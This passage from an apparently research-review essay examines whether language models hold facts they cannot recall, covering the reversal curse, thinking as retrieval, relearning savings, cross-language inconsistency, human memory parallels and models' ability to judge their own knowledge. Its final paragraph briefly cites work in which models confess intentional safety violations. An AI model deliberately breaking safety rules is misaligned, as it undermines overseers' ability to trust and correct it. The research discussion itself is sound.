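One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The list of answers had two correct entries, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model was most likely to answer "BMW", which has an engine also called the B58. Ranking the answers by how likely the model was to produce them put the correct answer higher in three of the eight pairs, so K was 3/8. The researchers had also trained a simple classifier to judge from the network's internal state whether an answer was right. It ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so K was 1.

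Across the three models, the classifier scored on average 40% higher than the best method that used only output probabilities. For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to these samples, the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of all questions. In those cases the network had information that distinguished the right answer from the wrong ones, though the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

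The classifier has the same advantage as a model choosing from a list of options, because it reads the network's state after the network has processed the question together with a candidate answer. Suppose a model learned who wrote a certain novel only from sentences that named the writer first. It would have no link from the title to the name when asked for the author, but it could go from the writer to the novel and register a match if shown the name. Some hidden knowledge may therefore be knowledge that the model can use only in the opposite direction from the one the question requires. The experiment asked each question in only one direction, so it can't show how much of the hidden knowledge is of this kind. A cleaner test would check whether the network's state already indicates the right name before the network is given a candidate.

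### Thinking as a source of cues

The objection also applies to thinking, because the model can write its own list of candidates. Asked who first played at the Boardwalk, a model with only forward links could note that the club was in Manchester, list Manchester bands of the period, and check each one. If Oasis is on the list with probability 0.8 and the forward link then confirms it with probability 0.95, the model succeeds 76% of the time on questions it would otherwise fail.

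GPT-5's actual recovery rate is close to this. Without thinking, it missed 26% of the reverse questions, and thinking recovered 19 points, or 73% of the misses. On direct questions it missed 17.1%, and thinking recovered 12 points, or 70%. Thinking therefore removed about the same share of errors in both directions. Cutting errors by 70% in both directions would have shrunk the gap between them from 8.9 points to 2.7, so the narrower gap doesn't show that thinking fixes anything specific to reversal.

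Calderon and colleagues give two arguments that thinking helps models find stored facts instead of working them out. The first is that thinking recovers encoded facts far more often than other facts. But both encoding tasks run forward, and a model needs that forward link to check a guess. The second is that answering these questions takes only one step. That is true for a model with a reverse link, but a model without one has to propose a candidate and then check it. They also found that models trained to think answered correctly more consistently when they thought first. This rules out the idea that thinking just produces more varied answers, one of which happens to be right, but a model that checks its guesses would also become more consistent.

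Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested what thinking contributes on two sets of 1,000 factual questions. While thinking, the models tended to list candidate answers, recall related facts or describe a plan for a search, and they seldom deduced anything step by step. To find out whether the content mattered, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no thinking, this still raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the benefit came partly from the extra computation. Past about 2,000 tokens, more repetition lowered accuracy on the harder set.

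Among the results on thinking, this is the strongest evidence for the retrieval account. A repeated phrase adds no information and names no candidates, yet with it the model produced facts that it had not produced from the question alone. The model might still have been weighing candidates internally, and the experiment didn't compare direct with reverse questions. But it does show that a model can have what it needs to answer and still fail for lack of computation.

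The repeated phrase never did as well as real thinking, so the content matters too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from each piece of thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer by tying it to the question, and showed the model the remaining list with thinking switched off. The model did better with this list than with meaningless text of similar length. The researchers call this factual priming, by analogy with how one idea brings related ones to mind in people. But the answer's name could still appear on the list in another connection, where it would act as a forward cue.

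The paper's own example shows how priming can work without a direct link. With thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings and correctly named Birendra. It also succeeded with thinking off when the earlier kings were in its prompt. People similarly find the letter before Q by reciting the alphabet up to it. The model needs a link from each king to the next, but not a direct one from "tenth" to Birendra.

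A model that writes its own cues can also write bad ones. On the harder set, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the thinking was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but the researchers still found a smaller gap when they compared attempts at the same question. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not do their best thinking on trivia questions by default, but that training on questions with checkable answers can improve it. This suggests that recall depends partly on a skill separate from what a model has stored.

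Letting a model think before it answers could help separate the accounts if researchers sorted reverse questions by how many answers are plausible. A model that proposes candidate answers and checks them should gain a lot from thinking when the question names a director and asks for one of their few films, but very little when it names an obscure woman and asks for her son. If the model has stored the reverse link but has trouble retrieving it, the number of candidates should matter much less.

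### Real facts appear in both orders

GPT-5 answers 74% of reverse questions about real facts, while models score almost nothing on invented ones. One-way storage could still be common, since the gap is probably due to real facts appearing in many texts, some of which state them in the opposite order. Wikipedia's paragraph on a band may name the band before the club, but an article about the club will probably do the opposite. Experimenters can control the order by using invented facts. Golovneva and colleagues found that after ordinary fine-tuning on facts that put the name first, models always scored 0% when given the description and asked for the name, while training in both directions brought a model with 7 billion weights close to 100%.

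To estimate how much this could explain, suppose GPT-5 learned a share s of WikiProfile's facts in both orders, recalls those equally well either way, and can't reverse the rest. Its score on reverse questions would be s × 82.9%, which equals 74% if s is 0.89. For GPT-4 and celebrities' parents, the scores of 79% and 33% give an s of 0.42. The lower share makes sense because few texts start with the parent and then mention the famous child. Lucky guesses and extra details in the questions also produce correct answers, so the true shares could be smaller.

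A defender of the retrieval account could reasonably reply that if the training text contained the reverse order once or twice, the model may have stored the fact in both directions, with a reverse entry too weak for an ordinary question to reach. Thinking could then bring it out. Researchers could test this on a model with published training text by searching that text for reverse-order sentences about each fact the model fails to reverse. Finding them for many of these facts would support the retrieval account, but if nearly all the facts lacked them, the missing-entry account would be the better explanation.

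### Tests that don't supply the answer as a cue

Another approach is to teach the model the reversed fact and time how quickly it learns. If the weights already contain a weak link from B to A, the model should need less training than it would for an unrelated fact. The toy memory shows why. Let r be the support that **b** already gives to **a**, and suppose that each training step closes half the remaining distance to 1. After n steps the support is

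1 − (1 − r)/2ⁿ

r passes 0.9 at the fourth step when it starts at 0 and at the third when it starts at 0.3. The forward-only table **b** **a**ᵀ has r = 0, the same as an empty table, so learning "A is B" would give the model no head start on "B is A".

Psychologists have long used faster relearning, which they call savings, to detect memories that people can neither recall nor recognize. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, applied the method to a model with 1.5 billion weights, using 576 invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". The model learned some facts correctly, saw the names and answers of others without the pairing, and learned wrong answers for others. It then trained on about 3,000 other new facts, which made it partly forget the original ones, before relearning the originals.

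Zhou measured progress by the log-odds of the right answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability among eight possible answers. Let g be how much the log-odds rose, averaged over several points in the first 16 relearning steps. The savings are then

S = average of (g for facts once learned − g for facts never paired)

S was 0.177, so the odds of the right answer grew about 19% more for facts the model had once learned. Learning an unseen fact took about four steps, and earlier learning saved about 0.69 of a step, or 18%. The model had no such advantage on facts for which it had learned a wrong answer, so practice with the question did not explain the result. The model had not fully forgotten the learned facts, but the advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for what it could still answer.

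Zhou's result shows that a model's answers can understate what training has left in its weights, but it isn't evidence about reversal, because Zhou taught and retaught every fact in the same direction. To test the reversal curse, researchers could first present one group of facts as "A is B" and a matched group with the same names unpaired, then time how fast the model learned "B is A" for each. They would need new facts, because each of Zhou's answers belonged to twelve names, so a reverse question would have had twelve correct replies. Equal speeds would favour the missing-entry account. Faster learning after "A is B" would suggest that forward training had left something usable in the other direction.

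An even better test would teach the model nothing about the facts being tested. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) did this for forward questions in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*. They had a small model memorize pairs of invented names joined by a meaningless token, after which it answered only 36% of ordinary questions about them. They then trained it briefly on ordinary questions about half the pairs, and it answered 76% of questions about the other half. Nothing in the second stage mentioned those pairs, so the answers must already have been in the weights, which makes this a clear demonstration of retrieval failure.

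The same design can test reversal, by training a model to answer reverse questions about some facts and then asking it reverse questions about others. Wu and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment on one small model. Training on reverse questions about 50 memorized pairs improved the model's answers to reverse questions about the other 50, and the improvement was larger when the model had memorized the pairs more thoroughly. This should not happen if the reversed facts were never stored.

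In another experiment, much more practice with reversed facts failed. *Latent learning* (2025) introduced a set of 20,000 invented facts in which 19,800 appear in both directions and 200 only forward. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a network on this set from scratch with ordinary next-token prediction, and it still could not reverse the 200. Wu and colleagues' model had already trained on ordinary text and had memorized its pairs before it saw any reverse questions, and either difference might matter. Repeating Wu and colleagues' experiment with larger models, and with pairs the model never memorized as a control, would show whether forward training leaves information in the model that practice with reverse questions can make retrievable.

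## Missing answers and contradictory answers

Hints, extra thinking and relearning can help show whether a model has stored a fact. The retrieval and divided-belief accounts also differ over what happens in the context where the model fails. In Elga and Rayo's examples, Jack has a gap because he has no name to offer for 23-H, while the witness has a conflict because she gives two definite but opposite descriptions of one man.

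| | Retrieval failure | Divided belief |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the failing context | None, or various wrong ones | The same contrary answer each time |
| After a reminder | The right answer comes back and nothing opposes it | The right answer meets a rival, which may persist |
| Other behaviour in that context | No sign of a contrary belief | Follows the contrary answer |

The missing-entry account also predicts a gap, but a reminder would then teach the fact instead of bringing it back.

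Retrieval failure can also produce the same wrong answer every time, if one strong rival keeps outweighing the right answer, as "BMW" did in the question about the Volvo B58. We can explain that error without assuming a separate body of belief about buses. When a wrong answer is stable, we need the other two rows to choose between the accounts.

The reversal curse looks like a missing answer, because GPT-4 either apologized or made up an answer when asked about Pfeiffer's son. Evidence specifically for divided belief has to come from cases where two answers conflict.

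### Experts who gave opposite predictions

One such case comes from bush fires, which spread more readily with the wind and up slopes. When the wind blows downhill, the fire's direction depends on whether wind or slope has the stronger effect. Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000), in *Knowledge partitioning*, asked fire experts to predict how bush fires would spread. The experts were usually accurate but made large errors when wind and slope were opposed.

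In a second experiment, the experts' predictions also depended on what kind of fire they thought it was. They expected a back-burn, which firefighters light to starve an advancing fire of fuel, to climb the slope against the wind. They expected an identical fire to run downhill with the wind if it was one firefighters had to control. Novices' predictions did not depend on the context in this way. The experts' habit makes sense given their experience, because firefighters light back-burns only in light winds, when slope matters most, while most of the fires they have to control occur in strong winds.

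This fits the first row of the divided-belief column, since the experts had a definite answer in each context and the answers were opposed. It is less clear that their beliefs were contradictory. Someone could mistakenly but consistently believe that back-burns climb against the wind and that other fires follow it. These beliefs contradict each other only if the experts also believed that a fire's direction doesn't depend on who lit it, as they surely would have said if asked.

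The Cultural Cognition Project's blog post *What exactly is going on in their heads?* interprets the result as closer to retrieval failure. On this reading, familiar cues bring experts' knowledge to mind, and without those cues it does not come. An expert who noticed the contradiction would regard it as an error. But Lewis also gave up one of his beliefs about Princeton once he noticed that they conflicted, so this reaction fits both accounts. Retrieval failure also explains only why the right prediction did not come to mind. The experts confidently made a wrong prediction, so something else must have guided them.

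That could have been a single rival rule that the word "back-burn" brings to mind. Divided belief would be a useful further explanation if a whole group of beliefs changed together. Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang found some evidence of this in 2002, when they taught people a U-shaped relationship between two quantities. One label usually appeared with the falling half of the curve and another with the rising half. When people later had to extend the curve, they answered under each label much like people who had learned only the half that went with it.

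*Context-Gated Knowledge Partitioning in Categorization* reports a similar result from four experiments in which people learned to sort items into categories. In some contexts, people ignored knowledge that they used in others. These are the best human cases for the divided-belief account, but they involve rules that people learned under different labels, not facts like who someone's mother is. The division also disappears when people learn a task quickly and become very good at it.

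### Readers who remembered a correction and ignored it

The context was a kind of fire in the experts' case, but it may be the kind of question in a well-known study of false information. In *Memory and Discredited Information*, an early report of work they published more fully in 1994, Johnson and Seifert (1992) had 64 students read thirteen short messages about a warehouse fire. Two of the three groups read in the fifth message that a closet held cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. One of these groups read a correction immediately afterward, explaining that the closet had been empty, and the other read it as the twelfth message. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

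The students then wrote down what they remembered, did an unrelated task for ten minutes and answered questions about the fire. Some questions were factual, and others required the students to draw conclusions, such as what could have caused the explosions. The table gives the average number of responses of each kind per student.

| | Corrected at once | Corrected later | Never told of paint or gas |
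|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled the correction | 90.9% | 100% | |
| References to paint or gas cylinders | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Conclusions that fit careless storage | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Conclusions that fit other causes | 2.9 | 3.3 | 5.4 |

Nearly everyone remembered the correction, yet the corrected groups used paint and gas to explain the fire far more often than the control group did. Leaving out the few who had forgotten the correction did not change the pattern. The students who read the correction at once had little time to draw conclusions from the false report first, so Johnson and Seifert concluded that people can retrieve and use discredited information even after a correction.

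Bendaña and Mandelbaum regard this as divided belief. They suggest that the false report went into a fragment about the causes of the fire and the correction into another, so questions about causes brought out the report and questions about corrections brought out the correction. They assume that people believe whatever they rely on to draw real conclusions. But some of the questions were only about what could have happened. A student who gave "burning paint" as a possible cause of toxic fumes might have been guessing, without believing that there had been any paint.

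A later experiment makes this more plausible. Connor Desai and Reimers (2019) gave a control group only the correction, so these people first read about the paint in the statement that the closet "reportedly" containing it had been empty. They mentioned paint and gas as often as people who had read the false report. Reading about something may therefore be enough to make it a candidate explanation, whether or not the reader ever believed it.

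*I know It's false, but I keep thinking* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) closely repeated the original study with 44 French speakers and found a smaller effect. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which relied on the false report. People who had read the report and its correction gave the answers based on the false report 21.7 of 60 points, against 15.8 for people who had never read it. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 1.52 in the 1994 version. Someone with no opinion would spread the points evenly and give these answers 15. The corrected readers leaned towards the false report but put almost two-thirds of their points elsewhere, which we would not expect from a fragment that represented the paint as real.

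Laurent and colleagues describe a retrieval explanation, in which the false report comes to mind automatically and people have to retrieve the correction to counter it. If the correction doesn't come to mind strongly enough, the false report influences the answer. Johnson and Seifert asked about corrections only after the questions about causes, so the questionnaire didn't remind people of the correction before they drew conclusions. Asking about the correction first, as in the second row of the table of predictions, would show whether a reminder is enough to counter the false report.

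The closest thing to such a test is *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), which reports that people given a detailed warning about the effect in advance relied less on retracted information but did not stop using it. This fits the conflict column slightly better, though a general warning about the effect is a poorer cue than a reminder that the closet was empty. Neither column explains why people rely less on the false report when they are given another cause of the fire. They seem to keep blaming the paint partly because a fire with explosions and toxic fumes needs an explanation, and the correction removes one without replacing it.

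### Remembering in two languages

The language of a question is a useful context for comparing people with models, because most facts do not depend on it. In *Language-dependent recall of autobiographical memories*, Marian and Neisser (2000) tested whether people recall memories more easily when the language spoken at recall matches the language spoken at the time of the event. Marian's earlier report, *Language-Dependent Memory* (1999), gives figures for what appear to be the same experiments.

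Twenty Cornell students who spoke Russian and English, and had moved to the United States at about 14, took part in what they believed was a study of storytelling. They spent half of the interview speaking Russian and half speaking English. In each half they heard eight prompt words, such as "birthday" or "snow", and for each one told the first story from their own lives that came to mind. In the Russian half, they told an average of 5.15 stories from times when people around them spoke Russian and 1.3 from times when people around them spoke English. In the English half, the averages were 2.85 and 3.35, respectively.

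In a second experiment, half of the prompt words were in the language not used for the interview. Both the language of the interview and the language of the prompt affected which memories people recalled. So language seems to work both as a specific cue and as part of the surroundings, like the water around Godden and Baddeley's divers.

These results are cases of retrieval, because all the students' stories could be true together and a different selection came to mind in each language. Marian's anecdote about a woman who had lived in the United States for more than a decade comes closer to a conflict. When someone asked in her native language for her apartment number, she gave the number of her flat in the old country. She quickly corrected herself without help, and said that the old number had popped into her mind because of how the person had asked. Her first answer was definite and wrong,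 but presumably she would still have gone home to the right flat.

The language of a question can also affect recall of general knowledge. Mandarin–English bilinguals asked to name a statue of someone with a raised arm looking into the distance were more likely to name the Statue of Liberty when asked in English and a statue of Mao when asked in Mandarin. Both answers are correct. On questions with only one correct answer, such as the capital of Illinois, language had some effect on speed but no reliable effect on accuracy.

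### Facts that models get right in one language only

Models can get a single-answer question right in one language and wrong in another. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested a range of open-weight models on everyday-knowledge questions in several languages. Granite-8B and Llama-3.1-8B scored about seven percentage points lower outside English, although both support several languages. Models with broader multilingual training, such as Gemma 3 and Aya, performed well in every language. Some models trained specifically for French, German or Italian did at least as well in that language as in English.

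As with rewording, average scores can hide how often a particular fact survives translation. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) therefore uses a measure that starts from what the model gets right in English:

consistency = 1 − P(wrong in the other language | right in English)

If a model judges 80 of 100 claims correctly in English, and 60 of those 80 correctly in Bulgarian, its consistency is 1 − 20/80, or 0.75. A measure that counted matching answers would also give credit for claims the model judged incorrectly in both languages.

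The task was to judge claims as TRUE or FALSE, so a model with no information about a claim still had to choose one, and a wrong choice would contradict its English answer. The scoring offers a way to tell such gaps from contrary beliefs. Each true claim has a false counterpart that differs in only one item, and the researchers score how strongly the model favours TRUE over FALSE as its next word. A model with a gap should score the two claims about the same, while a model with a contrary belief should score the false claim well above the true one, provided that the false claim matches that belief.

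### Where the two languages diverge

Researchers can also find where inside a network its answers in two languages diverge. They convert the internal state after each layer into a ranking of possible next words and track the rank of the correct answer. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) found that models process facts in much the same way for most of their layers, regardless of the question's language, and switch to language-specific representations only in the final layers. Most inconsistencies arose at that switch.

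*Paths Not Taken* (2025) describes the shared stage as closer to English. On this account, a model asked in Spanish for the main religion of Thailand first arrives at something like "Buddhism" and then, in later layers, translates it into "budismo". It can fail by never reaching the correct English answer, or by reaching it and then producing a wrong Spanish one.

*PolyFact* (2026) reports the first of these failures in a model's layers, where the correct answer ranked high in English but stayed low in the target language. The researchers then trained the model with a method that rewards consistent answers across languages. In the two examples they plotted, the target-language form rose in the early layers and overtook the English one in later layers.

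A model that reaches "Buddhism" at its English stage but can't produce "budismo" fits neither column of the table. It has retrieved the fact, so this isn't a retrieval failure in Tulving's sense, and the wrong word can be explained without a rival belief. The closest human parallel is the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a speaker has chosen a word but can't recall its sound. Models whose English stage also fails may fit the table better. They might have no answer at that stage, or a contrary one that the Spanish question reliably brings out.

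This evidence counts against treating each language as a fragment, because separate stores should give different results well before the final layers. It doesn't rule out fragments entirely, since some facts may still have separate copies, as Howe and Wingate's work suggests, and the two results could hold for different facts or different models.

If the problem is retrieval, a better cue should help, and another language is one possible cue. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) tested this by having models switch languages while they worked on a question. Switching improved both recall and consistency. Consistency rises automatically with accuracy. For example, if a model's errors in two languages were unrelated, raising its accuracy from 70% to 80% in both would raise the share of questions it gets right in both from 49% to 64%. After allowing for this, the paper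 found that one strategy still gained six points more consistency than its accuracy would predict, so the best-known facts can't explain the whole gain. Switching also used computing power more efficiently than doing more work in the original language, so the benefit didn't come only from extra attempts.

The paper concludes that a fact can be accessible in one language and latent in another, which is Tulving's distinction in new terms. But a divided model would also improve after switching to English if its English fragment held the right answer and its Bulgarian fragment held a wrong one. To tell these explanations apart, we would have to know what the model was doing in Bulgarian before it switched.

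### Whether the wrong answer stays the same

Repeated sampling can show this. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) put open questions to Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B-A3B and Llama 4 Maverick in several languages. For each fact, the researchers collected twenty answers with varied wording, ten at each of two temperatures (settings that control how readily a model picks less likely words). They translated the answers into English and compared how often each one appeared in each language. They call the models' factual behaviour across languages "systematically unstable".

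Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, shows how far two sets of answers differ, but it doesn't distinguish a gap from a conflict. Let P and Q be the shares of each answer in two languages and M the average of P and Q. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is the square root of

D = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

Suppose a model names the right author of a novel in all twenty English answers. Its twenty Bulgarian answers could all name the same wrong author, or they could name twenty different wrong authors. In both cases, no answer appears in both languages, so for each answer M is half of P or half of Q, every logarithm is 1, and D is 1, its maximum. D is therefore the same in both cases, although the first looks like a conflict and the second like a gap.

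Researchers could use the same samples to tell the two cases apart if they also measured how much the answers vary within each language. Two Bulgarian answers picked at random, with replacement, would match with probability 1 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. Researchers would need to compare this variation with the variation in English at the same temperature, since a high temperature scatters answers even when a model knows the fact.

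Within one language, the evidence points more towards missing answers than contradictory ones. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, many of GPT-3.5's changes of answer were between a wrong answer and declining to answer, as would happen if the model had no definite answer. Wording is also a poor way to divide a model's beliefs into fragments, because it did not reliably affect success in Calderon and colleagues' tests.

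Even a wrong answer that never varied would reflect a divided belief only if the model acted on it, and studies of language differences have mostly measured only answers. Suppose a model places a museum in the right city when asked in English but in the wrong one when asked in Bulgarian. Researchers could ask it in Bulgarian to plan a train journey to the museum, without asking where the museum is. If the model sends the traveller to the wrong city under many wordings, and only in Bulgarian, its behaviour would match the witness's. If it plans the right journey, the error probably lies in how it answers the question about the museum's location.

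The request would have to come in a fresh conversation, since a model that has already written down the wrong city may plan around it just because it is in the prompt. Smolin and Wilder's method could make the test more exact if researchers estimated a separate number for the model's belief in each language. If the two numbers differed, and each predicted the model's bets and recommendations in the corresponding language, that would be good evidence of divided belief.

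## Whether a model can tell a blocked answer from an absent one

The tip-of-the-tongue feeling is an imperfect but useful sign that an answer is blocked (in memory but not coming out) rather than absent (never learned). If models had a similar signal, their resemblance to human memory would go beyond forgetting and being reminded, and a model that said "I don't know" could also indicate whether the answer was probably blocked or absent.

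### Predicting a right answer

Most research concerns a simpler signal, which predicts whether the model's answer will be correct. An early study of it is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022). Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, cite that study among the evidence that researchers can get well-calibrated confidence scores from models, meaning that, for example, 60% of the answers with a score of 60% are right.

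Yona and colleagues point out that calibration isn't enough to identify errors. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are the same for right and wrong answers. AUROC is a better measure of how well scores separate the two. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. Yona and colleagues estimate that it usually falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. In their simulation of a model with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% required withholding 52% of the correct answers.

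Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked seven models whether they could answer each question correctly. They turned the reply into a score:

J = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

The AUROC ranged from 0.52 for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to 0.82 for the largest. After fine-tuning on facts, all seven models answered more questions correctly, but in six of them J became worse at predicting which ones. In another experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights correctly answered 87% of the questions it had trained on, but its AUROC on them was 0.46, no better than guessing. Training had made the answers easy to produce without updating the model's judgement of whether it could produce them.

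J therefore can't directly measure what the model can recall. Koriat similarly concluded that people judge what they know from whatever comes to mind. Fu and colleagues were inspired by his theory but say that their training method doesn't test it. They repaired the judgement by training it separately after the facts, which raised the AUROC above its original level in all seven models.

### Familiar and invented names

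Another possible signal is whether the model recognizes the person or thing in the question. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) reports that probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal state, can reliably distinguish known entities from unknown ones. The paper suggests using probes to steer a model towards a more general answer when it has no basis for a specific one.

Models don't always act on this information. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked four models for facts about invented subjects, covering 15 kinds of relation. The right response was always to decline, but the models often made something up. They did so more for relations that a simple formula describes well:

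object ≈ W × subject + b

Here the subject and object are columns of numbers inside the network, and W and b are fixed for each relation. The formula gives a result for any subject, including one that doesn't exist. When a relation doesn't fit such a formula, the model may have to rely on what it has stored about that subject, so it is more likely to decline if it has stored nothing. The better the formula fitted a relation, the more often models tended to invent an answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. People make a comparable mistake when they say the currency of a nonexistent country is on the tip of their tongue.

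Even a perfect detector of familiar names would be a poor way to tell blocked answers from absent ones. A model may have read a great deal about Tom Cruise without storing a particular fact about him, or may have stored one fact about someone it has hardly encountered. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that a system that declines to answer about unfamiliar entities will decline more often on rare ones. According to Calderon and colleagues, rare subjects are also where strong models most often fail to recall a fact they have stored. Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare subjects and 11.3 for popular ones. A model that declined whenever a name was unfamiliar would therefore decline many questions it could have answered with more thinking.

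### The missing test

These signals don't show whether a model can tell a blocked answer from an absent one, because researchers check them against whether the answer is right. Suppose a model recalls 60 of 100 facts, has stored another 30 that it can't recall, and lacks the last 10. If J is 0.9 for the first 60 and 0.2 for the rest, its AUROC is a perfect 1, even though J is the same for blocked and absent facts. Fu and colleagues' scoring would even penalize a tip-of-the-tongue state. They call it an "illusion" when a model judges that it can answer and then answers wrong, which is also what happens when someone insists they know a name and then can't produce the right one.

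A suitable test would use only questions that the model got wrong and measure

T = P(J for a blocked fact > J for an absent fact)

T would be 0.5 if the signal couldn't separate blocked answers from absent ones. Feeling-of-knowing experiments measure something close to this in people, and Nelson and colleagues' result gives a rough human benchmark of 0.65. I know of no similar published test of a model's own signal.

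In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) planned a related comparison. The study gave three small models descriptions of 200 everyday objects and asked for their names. When a model failed, it had to pick the object's description from a list. Failures followed by a correct pick are the better candidates for blocked names, and Cárdenas Piepereit planned to compare the network's internal states in these failures with those in the other failures. But the group sizes triggered a stopping rule, so the study compared failures followed by a correct pick with successful naming instead. The results differed between the models, and Cárdenas Piepereit states that the study does not measure a feeling of knowing.

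Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found a signal that appears only after a hint. They gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer, much as an experimenter might give someone the first sound of a word. For answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, while a random first token made every model worse.

The right first token could have helped the models guess. To check, Sok and colleagues compared it with a wrong token that suited the same type of answer and had about the same probability under the model. For the host city of the 1900 Olympics, for instance, they might compare the start of "Paris" with the start of "London". Four models continued the right start more confidently on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. So the models had some information that favoured the right answer,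 even though its first token had not been among their likely choices.

The models could seldom use this information unaided. When Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and keep the most confident result, accuracy improved only modestly, because the model was usually more confident in its own wrong start. A person in a tip-of-the-tongue state, by contrast, feels that they know the answer before anyone offers a hint. Confidence after a hint also doesn't prove that the model had stored a link from the question to the answer. Once the hint has led it to "Paris", the model can use whatever it has stored about Paris, as it can when given a list of options.

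WikiProfile's division between encoded and unencoded facts could provide the labels for a proper test. The strongest models would be poor choices, since GPT-5 failed to encode only about 100 of the 2,150 facts and Gemini 3 Pro about 40. The largest Gemma 3 model would work better, with roughly 500 facts that it hadn't encoded and 850 that it had encoded but didn't know without thinking. Researchers would have to compare facts about equally popular subjects, or a signal that only tracked familiarity could pass the test.

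### Judging when to think longer

A model could use such a signal to decide when to think. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models could reach 10% to 20% of the facts only by thinking, which takes time and computing power. Suppose a model fails on 50 blocked facts and 50 absent ones, and thinking recovers half of the blocked facts and a tenth of the absent ones, rates within the ranges they report. Thinking about all 100 would recover 30 answers, while thinking about only the blocked ones would recover 25 with half the computation. The model could look up the rest.

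Calderon and colleagues describe deciding when to think as a metacognitive problem, meaning that it requires a model to assess its own state. Yona and colleagues argue that a model's uncertainty should control when it searches for information, but their position paper doesn't test whether models can judge that more thinking would help. They also argue that a single confidence score isn't enough, because a model can be uncertain for different reasons. A low score doesn't indicate whether to think longer or look the answer up.

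Fu and colleagues had a Qwen model solve mathematics problems, stopped it at points along each solution, and asked whether it could solve the problem correctly. As the solution progressed, the score moved closer to a firm yes or a firm no. But they compared these scores with the model's final yes or no, so the result shows that the model grew more certain, not that its certainty was justified. Yona and colleagues cite studies in which longer reasoning made models give more false answers and decline less often.

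### How often leading models guess

Developers can also influence how readily a model declines to answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with its AA-Omniscience test. The test's "hallucination rate" is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. The October figures come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), both by Artificial Analysis.

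| Model | Date | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest, which is fewer than 5% of all questions. Argon guessed less often, but its accuracy was 10 percentage points lower. GPT-6.2 Astra was more accurate than either. We would expect this pattern if the models had similar signals and differed mainly in how confident they had to be before answering, but a comparison of a few models can't establish that.

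The rates can change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, though these figures may come from an earlier version of the test.

Artificial Analysis describes the rate as a tendency to guess when a model "does not know the correct answer". If the retrieval account is right about many of these errors, the model had stored the correct answers to some of the questions it got wrong. The rate also counts a refusal to answer the same way whether the model has the fact but can't recall it or doesn't have it at all.

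### What an honest "I don't know" would be

When GPT-4 said it didn't have the information about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it made a claim about what it had stored. Nothing in the research on these signals suggests that a model can support such a claim, or a claim that the answer is on the tip of its tongue. "I can't give you the answer" is safer because it is true whether the fact is blocked, absent or in another fragment.

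Yona and colleagues propose a standard of honesty that does not depend on whether a model has stored the right answer. A model expresses its uncertainty faithfully if the confidence of its wording matches how consistently it would give the same answer. They call confident errors that meet this standard "honest mistakes". Suppose a model confidently names BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58 bus nearly every time it is asked. On the retrieval account, the model failed to retrieve an answer it had stored, but it did not misrepresent its confidence. If it named a different company each time and sounded just as sure, its wording would be misleading.

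Attempts to train models to admit faults also suggest that such errors aren't lies. Yona and colleagues cite work in which models learned to confess intentional safety violations, but this did not carry over to false answers. They infer that a model can't report an error that it doesn't represent as an error.

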